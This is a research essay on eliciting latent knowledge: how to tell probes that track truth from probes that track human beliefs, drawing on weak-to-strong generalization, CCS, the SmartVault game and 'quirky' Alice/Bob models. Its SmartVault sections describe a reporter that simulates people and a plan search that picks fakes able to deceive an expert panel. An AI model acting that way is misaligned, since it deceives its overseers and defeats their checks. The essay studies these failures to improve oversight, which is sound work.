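They also consider making the reporter learn from fewer examples. If 10,000 labels are enough, developers can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. But a method for learning faster may itself favour the human simulator, for instance by letting the reporter reuse the predictor's knowledge of people.

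Their last suggestion is to find the few labels that tip training towards the human simulator, and discard or recheck them. If developers have some situations in which the two reporters would answer differently, they can estimate how much each training label affected the answers there.

With two finished probes, this last step is easy, because only the labels on disagreements affect the choice. The example with mistaken labels has about 111 disagreements, which include 18 of the 20 mistakes. Throwing out these labels would leave no evidence, so the researcher has to check them again. If the second check corrects half of all the mistakes, the score improves to 57 to 46, a lead of only about one standard deviation. The researcher should recheck every disagreement, because rechecking only those that the expected winner lost would bias the result, and should not tell the labellers which probe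 gave which answer.

### How well models predict people

Studies of simulated surveys and exams give only indirect evidence of how often a model wrongly predicts that people will answer an easy question incorrectly.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on predicting how groups of people had answered questions from 20 data sets, including moral dilemmas, opinion surveys and factual questions. A model scores 0 if it does no better than assuming that people choose every option equally often, and 100 if it exactly predicts the share of people choosing each option. The best model scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero. Tuning a model to follow instructions improved its predictions where people largely agreed and worsened them where people were divided. People largely agree on easy factual questions, so these are probably among the questions with the fewest simulation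 errors.

Newer models do better, but they still make sizeable errors. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally good estimate. Sixteen models matched between 6 and 23 people on older surveys, and between 7 and 49 on polls conducted after the models' training. The second range is higher partly because those polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, which models predict better. Claude Fable 5.2 was the best. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, matching 23 people means a typical error of 10 percentage points, and matching 49 means 7 points.

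An error of 10 points rarely matters on an easy question. If 95% of people know that spiders aren't insects and the model predicts 85%, it still gets the majority verdict right. But the tenth of questions with the largest errors accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and some of those errors may be large enough to reverse a verdict.

The direction of the errors also matters. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave more than 20 models questions from medical, language and college-admission exams, together with the correct answers, and asked how hard each question was. They compared the estimates with real test-takers' results, using a correlation that is 0 if the two rankings are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The correlation was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for GPT-4.1. The advanced models generally underestimated how hard the questions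 were. Asking a model to play a weak student didn't reliably help, because it often still solved problems that such a student would get wrong.

A human-belief candidate with the same bias would predict that people know things they don't. On those questions its answer is correct, so it agrees with the truth candidate. The researcher needs the opposite error, where the candidate predicts a mistake that people don't make, as with the spiders. Only that error produces a disagreement that a correct label can settle, so 6% may be too high a guess.

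The same bias also makes mistaken labels less harmful. If the human-belief candidate predicts only half of the labellers' 20 mistakes, the score in the example is 57 to 46 instead of 56 to 55. But Li and colleagues studied the models' written estimates, and a model's activations may contain a better prediction of human beliefs than the one it gives when asked.

The truth candidate may also share some of the labellers' mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people and models tended to fail on similar everyday problems about cause and effect, in which changing one word changes the correct answer. In 15 of 22 combinations of topic and format, one 12-billion-parameter model's answers correlated with individual people's answers as closely as those people's answers correlated with their own. If the truth candidate makes the same mistake as the labellers, the wrong label no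 longer counts against it. The researcher is then more likely to choose the truth candidate, but should expect less from it because it shares people's mistakes.

### Whether strong models copy their supervisors' mistakes

So far the researcher has been choosing between two finished probes. Predictable mistakes in people's labels could also do harm earlier, when researchers use those labels to train a model or fit a probe, because it could learn to predict what the labellers would say instead of what is true.

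*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested this with a small model in the place of the human labellers. The small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, with some mistakes. A larger model, the student, learned from those labels alone. For comparison, another copy of the larger model learned from correct labels. The paper measures success by the share of the gap that the student closes:

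$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{small model}}{\text{large model with correct labels} - \text{small model}}$$

If the small model is right 70% of the time, the student 80%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two.

Students nearly always did better than the small models that had labelled their data. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap, but when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. They also copied some mistakes, since they agreed with the small model more often than the small model was right. When a student was much larger than the small model, its accuracy often rose and then fell as it learned the mistakes, all within the first pass through the training data.

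Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones. Adding a term to the training loss that rewards confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels, reduced the copying further. For the largest students with the smallest supervisors, this term raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

But how much a student copies its supervisor's mistakes depends on how easy they are to predict. In one experiment, the student was a linear probe on a model's activations, and the supervisors were probes that used only some of those activations. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than its supervisor. When the experimenters replaced the supervisor's mistakes with an equal number of random ones, the student was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. We would expect this contrast from Friedl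 and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes.

Human mistakes may well be easier for a large model to predict than a small model's mistakes. The large models had not been trained to imitate small ones, whereas learning from human text is largely practice at predicting what people will say. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* warns that future models may copy human errors more easily than its students copied the errors of small models. A human-belief candidate would make this copying easy, so the good result for large students doesn't carry over directly to human labellers.

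Later work supports this reading. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that a simple linear student inherits the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. They give two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 when the largest part of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6 when it does not. A model that represents human mistakes would be in the second case. Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can in general determine which supervisor will help a given student, but that a limited number of correct labels can.

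Stopping the training early may help. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found that in a simplified neural network with plenty of data, the student first corrects wrong labels but can get worse if it is trained too long. It is hard to know when to stop, because the researcher needs correct labels to see when accuracy begins to fall.

Simply removing suspicious labels can also hurt the student's performance. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found that filtering out wrong labels in mathematics can leave a lower-quality set of questions, so the student does worse on hard ones. When they improved both the labels and the questions, some students recovered the whole performance gap. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes learning which labels to trust. It cites evidence that confidently wrong labels do the most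 damage when the new questions differ from the training questions.

### Why the more accurate probe may not be the truth probe

A probe that leads 58 to 38 is probably more accurate than the other on these questions. The researcher still needs a reason to think that the more accurate probe is the truth candidate.

The truth probe and the human-belief probe might read the same signal. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) got answers from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two models that are now very old, both by asking directly and by reading the models' activations with a probe. The probes were more accurate on all three sets of questions, by less than one percentage point for GPT-J on one set and by more than 20 on another. But on two of the three sets, the probe and the direct answer rarely contradicted each other with high confidence on both sides. Much of the probes' advantage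 came from better calibration, meaning that their probabilities were closer to how often they were right. Their higher accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that the models represented the right answers and gave wrong ones.

A difference in calibration alone could produce the score in the example. Suppose two probes read the same signal, but one is well calibrated and the other is biased towards "true", so it labels a statement true once the well-calibrated probability passes 0.3. The probes then disagree only on statements whose well-calibrated probability lies between 0.3 and 0.5. If these are spread evenly over that range, 60% of them are false. Over 95 disagreements, the well-calibrated probe would be right on 57 and the biased one on 38. That is practically the same result as before, although neither probe represents anything that the other doesn't.

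A researcher can guard against this by adjusting each probe's cutoff on separate labelled questions before comparing the probes. It also helps to keep a separate count of the disagreements where both probes' scores are far from 0.5. If nearly all of the 95 disagreements involve a score close to 0.5, the result is weak evidence about what either probe tracks.

Even when the signals differ, the human-belief candidate may be the more accurate one. If its error rate is 3% and the truth candidate's is still 4%, the truth candidate loses by about 29 to 39, even if every label is correct. This can easily happen on subjects people write about constantly but the model understands poorly, because the model can learn what people say about them even if it can't work out the answers.

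Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, describe something like this in six small models reading school mathematics. For example, a student solving $2n+3 \leq 3n-7$ might choose the wrong option "$2 \leq n$" after using the same operation instead of its inverse. Their probes picked the right misconception out of 23 in 41% to 47% of cases, compared with 9.6% for always guessing the most common one. The probes did almost as well when the model had read only the question, without the options. Probes for whether an option was correct were 74% to 79% accurate, compared with 75% for always answering "incorrect".

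These models thus carried a good deal of information about likely mistakes but much less about the right answers, at least in a form a linear probe could read. This is a clear reason not to assume premise 4 for small models. The probes for mistakes don't amount to a full human-belief candidate, because the data didn't include how many students chose each option. Some of the probes' success may also come from question features that correlate with certain misconceptions.

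The truth candidate should be more accurate in one situation. A model might compute what people believe by starting from its own estimate of what is true and changing the answer on questions that seem likely to fool people. The human-belief candidate would then repeat all of the truth candidate's errors and add others where the model wrongly predicts that people will be fooled. If the truth candidate's error rate were 4% and the human-belief candidate's were 6%, they would disagree on only 20 questions in 1,000, and the truth candidate would be right on all 20.

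A score of 20 to 0 is much better evidence than 58 to 38, and a biased cutoff is unlikely to produce it. The researcher can also read the 20 questions. If the losing probe's answers look like random errors, it may just be a worse probe for truth. If they are mostly familiar misconceptions, it probably tracks somebody's beliefs. The researcher can't tell from the labels whether it mispredicts these labellers or correctly predicts less informed people, but in either case it isn't the truth candidate. Even if the other probe clearly wins on easy questions, it may not track truth on hard ones.

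### What happens as models predict people better

Simulation errors should become rarer as models improve, so this evidence would disappear in the most capable models, where people most need it. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested 85 small models trained with different amounts of computation. More computation steadily improved predictions of survey answers, choices in psychology experiments and changes in people's lives over the years.

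The improvement was uneven. Ziems and colleagues don't expect scale alone to improve predictions in at least a third of the psychology experiments. For example, models of different sizes were about equally bad at predicting people's aversion to risk, and further training on the experiments didn't change this. Predictions also improved more slowly for groups that English-language web pages rarely mention. GPT-5's poor difficulty estimates similarly suggest that models may be quicker to learn what people think than where people go wrong.

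How much the researcher loses depends on whether the truth candidate improves too. The following table assumes correct labels and independent errors, except in the last column.

| Errors of the truth candidate | Errors of the human-belief candidate | Easy questions needed for a lead of two standard deviations | Disagreements among them | Share of predictable label mistakes that cancels the lead |
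|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6% | 950 | 90 | 2.2% |
| 2% | 3% | 1,950 | 95 | 1.0% |
| 0.4% | 0.6% | 9,950 | 99 | 0.2% |
| 4% | 5% | 3,450 | 296 | 1.1% |

If both error rates fall in the same proportion, the researcher needs many more questions but hardly any more labels, because people only label the disagreements, and there are always about a hundred of those. Running the probes on the extra questions takes little compute. The labels must be very accurate, however. In the third row, about 20 predictable mistakes among almost 10,000 questions would cancel the lead, and nearly all of them would be among the disagreements.

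The last row is more worrying. The human-belief candidate improves while the truth candidate doesn't, and the number of labels needed more than triples. If the human-belief candidate improves a little further, the truth candidate loses its lead and then falls behind, which more labels can't fix.

The researcher can at least avoid helping the human-belief candidate by keeping labellers' earlier verdicts out of the prompts on which the probes are run. Bang and colleagues found that a model predicts a survey much better after seeing real answers from it. With half of the results in the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2's predictions of weekly polls were worth about 50 people's answers, up from 31.

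It might also help to recruit labellers whose answers the model predicts badly. On surveys from Africa and Latin America, even the best model was only as informative as 13 to 17 respondents. A farmer in a region that the web hardly covers may know which local crop survives a drought, while the human-belief candidate predicts the farmer's answer poorly. But if the model has equally little information about the crop, the truth candidate's answer would also be a guess, and the farmer's correct label would eliminate the truth candidate about as often as the human-belief candidate.

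## Better-informed human beliefs as further candidates

Each time the labels improve, they still fit another human-belief candidate. Suppose a gemmologist enters the SmartVault after each run and examines the stone. Because she catches fakes that look fine on camera, her labels can rule out a probe for what somebody watching the video would conclude, but not one for what a gemmologist would conclude after examining the stone. That second probe agrees with every label she gives, and it differs from a perfect truth probe only when she would make a mistake, such as when a fake is good enough to fool her.

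The same reply can be given for any labelling procedure. We can define a candidate that always gives the verdict the procedure would give, even on questions where no one runs it. Premises 1 and 2 of the no-overlap argument then hold by definition, so a correct label from the procedure can never favour the truth candidate over this one. A researcher who discovers that the procedure makes mistakes can switch to a better one, but we can define a matching candidate for that procedure too.

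The procedure doesn't have to involve human judgement. A candidate could be what a river gauge will read, or what a proof checker will accept. The proof-checker candidate differs from the truth only if the program has a bug or someone has formalised the wrong statement, so it is hardly a worry. How much harm a candidate could do depends on where its procedure would go wrong.

### Three ways to get better labels for the SmartVault

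Christiano and colleagues worked through this problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible case, however unlikely, in which the training could produce a bad reporter.

In their main test case, the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. A person's net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for each point in space, giving what is there. The direct translator finds the diamond among these points and converts its position into one of the values in the person's net. The human simulator works out its answer using the person's net.

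The builder's first improvement is to have the operator tamper with the camera and then label the result. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer who considers three at random will include the exploited one only 3% of the time. The observer will therefore usually find no sign of tampering and conclude that nobody has touched the camera, so a reporter that simulates the observer gets most of these labels wrong.

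The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks for all 100 tricks. This reporter misses a trick only if the predictor misses it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so the direct translator no longer does better on any label. The two reporters differ when the system finds an attack that nobody would recognise, such as one that uses an unfamiliar fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory. A human operator could trigger that attack only by accident and would be as surprised as the observer, so predicting the operator's answer doesn't help either.

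The builder next uses AI assistants, trained by methods such as debate, to teach people what they don't know about transistors. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and work well. An operator with the new knowledge can stage the memory attack and label it. Even a perfectly thorough person without that knowledge would miss the attack, so these labels rule out the previous bad reporter.

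The breaker next replies that the predictor learned through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors and doesn't require anyone to understand the result. Training a system that predicts how proteins fold may be much cheaper than training one that can also explain why. If developers can spend only a little more than the predictor itself cost, people may never understand everything it has learned. A bad reporter could then reason with the best understanding that people can reach on that budget.

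Without the budget limit, this counterexample would fail, and a reader commenting on *Prizes for ELK proposals* asks whether the problem would then be solved. Another comment there explains that the limit exists because a developer who forces a model to use concepts that people share may get a worse predictor and lose out to a competitor who doesn't do this.

The builder's third proposal is to give people the results of gradient descent directly. A computer searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them, with AI help, best predict the videos. People adopt the changed picture and use it to label. If the search is as efficient as the predictor's own training, people gain the knowledge that the previous bad reporter lacked.

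But the model of the world that predicts best may not contain diamonds. People who adopted a model made only of atoms could predict every frame of the video, yet they couldn't tell whether the diamond was present without knowing which arrangements of atoms count as the diamond. Christiano and colleagues compare this to being given the code of a simulation of our universe. With enough time, people might recognise themselves in it, and the right interpretation might then be obvious. But nobody has a general method for identifying the right interpretation, and a naive search for one that gives plausible answers could find a human simulator again.

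| Source of the labels | Bad reporter ruled out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody watching the video | none of this kind | the reporter simulates the observer |
| An operator who staged the tampering | the observer | it simulates someone who checks every trick people know |
| An operator taught by AI assistants | the thorough person with old knowledge | it simulates the best understanding people can afford |
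| People who adopt the best available model | the best understanding people can afford | the model has no "diamond", so people can't label |

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report, offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, the Center received 197 proposals, most of which explored approaches it had already considered. This is some evidence that the report hadn't overlooked an easy answer, though the Center was judging proposals against its own list.

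### An upper bound on human understanding

In an online discussion, somebody suggested asking a system to predict the answers of a person with an IQ of 1,400. Someone on the report's side replied with a more general counterexample, a reporter that reasons with the best picture of the world people could get by combining all such tricks. If the predictor still has information that this picture lacks, then by assumption nobody could have constructed a training example that separates this reporter from the direct translator.

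The no-overlap claim is true almost by definition for this candidate. If the candidate is right wherever any available procedure would be right, nobody can check a question on which it is wrong. The argument is therefore hard to refute, but it leaves open whether any predictor has knowledge beyond the bound and whether training would ever produce a reporter that reasons this way.

### Whether a real network contains such a candidate

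One can always define a rival that fits the labels, such as a reporter that answers every question correctly except in 2022, when it outputs "banana". Christiano and colleagues ignore such rivals because they expect ordinary methods of discouraging needlessly complex solutions to remove them. A candidate that represents well-informed opinion is more worrying only if there is some reason a network would contain it.

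Better-informed human beliefs are less of a problem for a researcher with probes than for a developer who trains a reporter. Training can produce a reporter that does a lot of its own reasoning. A linear probe can only multiply and add, so it can report what a panel of experts would conclude only if the model has nearly worked that out already. The labels therefore need to rule out only the candidates that the model contains, not every candidate that somebody can describe.

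Experts write a great deal, so representing what they would say would help a model predict their text. Representing the verdicts of a panel with a year to investigate and assistants that don't exist yet would help less, because no such panel has written any text. It would be more useful if developers used the panel's verdicts as rewards in training, because predicting them would then help the model earn higher reward.

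A reader of Burns's proposal suggested a more likely rival, a signal for what generally accurate authors would say. It would predict careful writing about as well as truth does, and would differ from truth only where those authors share an error. Burns agreed that models probably represent this in many settings, but expected truth to be more useful in some, such as a prompt that lists correct answers to questions too hard for any person. Ordinary text contains few such lists. Training on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check probably makes models more likely to represent truth, at least in those subjects.

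### How many truth-like features there are

Burns's plan requires the list of truth-like features to be short. Burns and colleagues wrote that few other features are likely to share truth's consistency. Burns later named three candidates for a very capable model: what a person would say, what the model takes to be true, and what a misaligned AI system would say. A critic replied that a model good at role-play might have hundreds of such features, including one for a superhumanly clever anarcho-syndicalist, and that the majority of them needn't be right.

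Farquhar and colleagues also expect many candidates, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. They doubt that stricter consistency tests would help much, because a signal for someone's beliefs could pass them too.

Their experiments give this view only partial support. In one, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review. Three unsupervised methods then predicted the reviews' sentiment no better than chance. Two of them, and a substantial number of CCS runs, accurately identified the added word instead, but that word doesn't represent anyone's belief. In another experiment, the prompt stated Alice's opinion of the review. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probe might have detected only whether Alice's word, "positive" or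 "negative", matched the word at the end of the text.

In the subtler experiment, many CCS probes predicted an answer that Alice hadn't stated. This result is more convincing because the probes couldn't have found that answer by matching words. But the examples in the prompt showed Alice naming the wrong topic on purpose whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The probes may track what she would say rather than what she believes.

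Every prompt in the Alice experiments mentions her. A signal that appears only when the prompt introduces someone doesn't contradict Burns's claim, which concerns features that a model represents on every question. A researcher can leave Alice out more easily than the implied author of a text, who may be enough to change what a probe finds. On TruthfulQA, the unsupervised methods applied to a 70-billion-parameter model did better when the prompt described a professor who avoids common myths, and also when Farquhar and colleagues removed the professor and kept only the instructions.

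#### Exponentially many directions

Another commenter argued that the list could be astronomically long. Suppose the activations for fact number $i$ are a list $e_i$ of $d$ numbers, with a 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else, and the activations for its negation are $-e_i$. Take any direction $v$ whose entries are all either 1 or −1. Then

$$v \cdot e_i = v_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad v \cdot (-e_i) = -v_i$$

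Whichever $v$ we choose, one of these is 1 and the other is −1, so the probe accepts either the fact or its negation and rejects the other. Each of the $d$ entries has two possible values, so there are $2^d$ consistent probes. With three facts there are eight probes, of which one is right about everything, one is wrong about everything, and six are right about some facts and wrong about others. For $d = 4{,}096$, the size of the activations in GPT-J, the number of consistent probes has 1,234 digits.

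The theorem by Farquhar and colleagues left open whether linear probes could express arbitrary rules. They can in this arrangement, where every fact has its own position. The commenter didn't think real models are arranged like this, and the success of probes on new questions is evidence against it, because a label on one fact would provide no information about any other if each had its own position.

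The commenter thought it more likely that models encode facts in groups, such as the facts that Democrats accept and Republicans don't. A direction could then be right about some groups and wrong about others. Twenty groups would give $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million candidates.

Someone objected that the number of features a network's parameters have room for grows roughly as $d^2 \log d$, not exponentially. The disagreement was partly about the word "feature". The commenter counted every direction that passes the consistency test, while the objector meant independent pieces of information. The example above has $2^d$ directions but only $d$ independent facts.

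A researcher needs only 20 correct labels, one from each group, to choose among the $2^{20}$ combinations, and could collect thousands. But every group has to contain at least one question that somebody can check. If the facts about undetectable tampering form their own group, labels from the other groups don't determine how the probe answers questions about it.

#### Attempts to count them

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, looked for multiple truth-like directions in two old models, GPT-J and UnifiedQA. Roger trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, each with a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. In UnifiedQA, the first probe was right 92% of the time, the second was right 91% of the time, and later ones were only slightly worse. Combinations of these probes often worked well too. Specifying which of the 20 directions to include takes 20 bits,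 so Roger concluded that a researcher would need at least that many, far more than the one to three that Burns had expected.

Burns replied that the 20 probes might all sort texts in practically the same way. If a model stores the same number in 20 places, with a small error in each, then 20 perpendicular probes can all be accurate while reading the same number. Another of Roger's results fits this explanation. After Roger removed a single direction, the difference between the average activations for true and false texts, neither CCS nor a probe trained on correct labels did better than chance.

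We can't tell from either result how many sets of beliefs the model represents. Two probes that are right on 92% and 91% of questions can disagree on at most 17% of them. These were also standard test questions with answers supplied by people, on which truth and informed opinion would mostly coincide. Counting the candidates would require running all 20 probes on questions that informed people get wrong and checking whether the probes' answers differ. It also isn't clear that all of them count as truth-like. On new questions, the loss of CCS probes was sometimes above 0.20, the loss a probe would get by giving every text a probability of 0.4.

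A newer method by Schouten and Bloem finds the consistent directions without training a series of probes. For each direction, they measure how much the activations vary, then how much they vary after adding together the activations for the two texts in each pair. Along a consistent direction, the two texts have opposite values, so their sum is close to zero and most of the variation disappears. They applied the method to Llama-2-7b.

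One direction stood out clearly on Amazon reviews, and two did on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. One of the COPA directions sorted the possible answers by how pleasant they were. For a host who served dinner, it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The other sorted the answers by correctness with 70% accuracy, although ordinary CCS was usually close to chance on these questions. On statements about cities, three perpendicular directions together encoded whether a statement was true and whether it contained a negation.

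These lists are short, but people had designed the pairs to differ in only one or two respects, so the lists don't establish how many features the model would have on a more varied set of questions. None of the extra directions found here is an obvious candidate for somebody's beliefs.

### Whether a simple signal for truth would settle it

Christiano, discussing Burns's proposal, thought that the number of other truth-like features wouldn't be a big problem if a model represented truth simply enough. He argued that if a linear probe can read truth from the model, reporting it is much simpler than computing answers that merely look true. Stricter consistency checks should then eliminate most of the remaining truth-like features. Christiano thought this more likely than not, at least for some time after models surpass people. Burns gave a probability of 75% to 80% to a slightly broader claim,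 which allowed for changes to the prompt or the training.

The 2021 report describes how this could fail. A person's picture of the world has a fixed size, so the description of a human simulator has a fixed length. The direct translator needs a longer description as more layers separate the predictor's concepts from the person's. To count the people in a room, it might have to translate fields into atoms, atoms into molecules, and molecules into solid objects. With enough layers, the human simulator becomes simpler than the direct translator.

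Even if truth is simple to read, that simplicity helps more with training a reporter than with choosing between two finished probes. A reporter that had to simulate a well-informed person from scratch would be complicated. But if the model has already worked out what such a person would conclude, a linear probe may be able to read that conclusion as easily as the truth. Sturgeon and colleagues read the beliefs of past eras this way. Christiano and colleagues note that a neuron that seems to represent the diamond may instead represent a person's belief that there is a diamond, and they suggest that its connections to other neurons might reveal the difference.

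### What a probe for the best-informed people would be worth

Suppose the researcher ends up with a probe for what a panel of experts would conclude after a year of investigation with AI assistants. The probe would still be very useful, because it would give the panel's verdict in seconds, detect all 100 known camera tricks and correct almost every popular misconception. But the panel couldn't use it to correct its own mistakes, because the probe would repeat them.

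The danger is greatest if a system searches for plans that the probe approves. Suppose there are a million plans for the SmartVault, of which 1,000 protect the diamond and 10 replace it with a fake that would deceive even the panel. The probe approves these 1,010 plans and correctly rejects the rest. A system that picked an approved plan at random would pick a bad one about 1% of the time. But a system might instead pick the plan most certain to win approval. A plan that protects the diamond may have a 2% chance of ending in a visible theft, whereas a plan that controls everything the panel could examine has almost none. The system would then choose one of the 10 fakes every time, although the probe is wrong about only one plan in 100,000.

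It is therefore safer to keep the probe out of the search and use it only to check the plan the system chooses. If the search optimizes only for a convincing video, many of the deceptive plans it finds will fool the people watching but not the panel, and the probe will catch those.

A researcher who has both the truth probe and the panel's probe, but can't tell which is which, can also reject any plan for which either one reports the diamond gone. The commenter who described the $2^d$ directions proposed a similar rule. If the truth probe is right, this rule blocks every theft, but it sometimes rejects a good plan because the panel would have been suspicious. That tradeoff is worthwhile with two candidates and probably with eight. With a million arbitrary candidates, at least one would report the diamond gone for any given plan, so the vault could never act.

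## Experiments on whether a choice made on easy questions holds on hard ones

Suppose two probes disagree on a question and a correct label rules one of them out. The researcher now wants to use the other on questions that nobody can check, such as whether a system has tampered with a camera in a way no expert would recognise. The label helps only if the remaining probe still tracks truth on those questions. It may not, because a probe can track truth on the kinds of question that get labels and track something else on the rest.

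No experiment can directly test whether a choice made on easy questions holds on questions people can't check, because there is no known answer to compare the probe with. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the same difficulty with training AI systems on easy tasks and hoping they do well on hard ones. If this transfer were predictable, nobody would need to evaluate the hard tasks, but confirming that it works requires some way of evaluating them.

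Researchers therefore use questions with known answers as a stand-in. They class some of these questions as hard, fit the probes without using the answers to the hard ones, and then use those answers to score the probes.

### Models trained to answer as Bob would

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a set of models for this purpose. They wrote 12 sets of yes-no questions and fine-tuned models to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice, and by a faulty rule if it mentioned Bob. For "37 + 15 = 62", the model should answer "false" for Alice and "true" for Bob, who accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. Some of the other rules are:

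| Question | Bob answers "yes" if | A question is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | it lies east of Greenwich | the city is small |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | it is the region's largest city | the city is small |
| Did this person write this book? | the first name is right | few readers have rated the book |
| Is this review favourable? | it contains a word from a list of positive words | a group of language models predicts the answer poorly |

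Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each set, 96 in total. All are small and old by now, and the largest had 12 billion parameters. The researchers counted the easiest quarter of each set as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. In the main test, they fitted a linear probe to the easy questions in Alice's prompts and applied it to the hard questions in Bob's, where it had to give the right answer even though the model's own output was often wrong.

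What this test can establish depends on which alternatives to truth the labels have already ruled out. One alternative is a signal for what Bob would answer, whoever the prompt mentions. This signal doesn't fit the labels in Alice's prompts, because the correct label for "37 + 15 = 62" is "false" and Bob's answer is "true". Another alternative is a signal for what the model is about to output. In Alice's prompts, the model also outputs "false" for this equation. As Mallen and colleagues point out, truth and output fit all the labels in these prompts equally well, apart from the model's occasional mistakes.

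| Probe fitted on | Tested on | Do the labels separate truth from Bob's rule? | Do they separate truth from the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's questions | Bob's questions | yes | no |
| Alice's easy questions | Alice's hard questions | yes | no |
| Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions | yes | no |
| Bob's questions, with Bob's answers as labels | Alice's questions | yes, in favour of Bob's rule | yes, in favour of the output |
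| Bob's questions, with correct labels | Bob's hard questions | yes | yes |

The model's output is the more instructive alternative to the truth for the no-overlap claim. If people's approval had shaped the model's answers, its output might match their beliefs, and labels on easy questions would then not distinguish that output from the truth.

### How well the probes transferred

Mallen and colleagues measured how much of a performance gap a probe recovered, as in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, but using AUROC instead of accuracy. A probe fitted to Bob's answers set the lower end of the gap, scoring 0.53 for truth on Bob's hard questions. A probe fitted to correct answers in Alice's prompts set the upper end, scoring 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best method scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, recovering about three quarters of the gap.

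| Method | Alice to Bob, all difficulties | Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on paired texts | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on paired texts | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| CCS, fitted on Alice's questions | 66% | 54% |
| CCS, fitted on all the questions | not tested | 15% |

The paired texts end in the two possible answers, as in CCS. Logistic regression is a linear classifier, and difference in means uses the direction from the average activations for false statements to the average for true ones.

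These results are encouraging because the probes mostly tracked truth, although none of their training labels favored truth over the model's output. In the test that covered all difficulties, this held even when Mallen and colleagues counted only questions on which Alice and Bob disagree. The 0.79 comes from a less strict measure, which also counts hard questions on which Bob's rule happens to give the right answer. A probe trained with correct labels for Bob's own questions reached about 0.86, so the probes trained on Alice's prompts missed some of the available information.

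Methods that need no labels are attractive mainly because researchers can fit them directly to the questions nobody can answer. But when Mallen and colleagues fitted CCS directly to the hard questions, the share recovered fell from 54% to 15% (last row of the table), even though they used correct answers to determine which end of the probe's scale meant "true". CCS had another advantage, which was that a probe's performance on Alice's easy questions predicted its performance on Bob's hard ones well. For probes fitted with labels, it predicted this poorly, so an excellent score on easy questions was little evidence of how such a probe would do elsewhere.

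Whether a probe tracked truth depended largely on its layer. In Bob's prompts, probes on the middle layers usually tracked truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Jayabahu's probes in the game of allies and rivals also reversed only in the later layers. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe achieves 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance. If chance is 0.5 and the best layer scores 0.90, this is the first layer to reach 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88. The rule requires only answers to easy questions, so a researcher could apply it in a real case. However, they adopted it partly because the middle layers had done better in these same experiments, so success on other models would be stronger evidence that it works.

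The averages also combine tasks with very different results. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on hemispheres and on reviews, but 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. For capitals and authors, the gap was too small for the percentage to mean much.

The wording of the questions also mattered. In one 7-billion-parameter model, using a mixture of at least ten question formats instead of one reduced the share that CCS recovered from 67% to about zero, while the share that the best method recovered fell only from 87% to 83%.

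### Detecting the change instead of reading the truth

A less ambitious plan is to detect when a model has stopped tracking truth, without trying to read the right answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded the probes' normal scores on Alice's easy questions, then flagged unusual patterns. The best versions of this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that anomaly detection worked partly by detecting the name. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested on names that hadn't been used to train the detector. In a comparison on one model, detection improved on only one task and was worse or unchanged on the rest. Among detectors given only trusted examples beforehand, the best averaged 0.85 on that model and 0.76 on a more capable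 one. On the latter, detection worked well for arithmetic but was close to chance for city populations and reviews, although the model had learned to treat the two groups of names differently on those tasks.

The truth probes can't have benefited from the names in this way. All of Bob's questions mention Bob, so his name doesn't help rank true statements above false ones.

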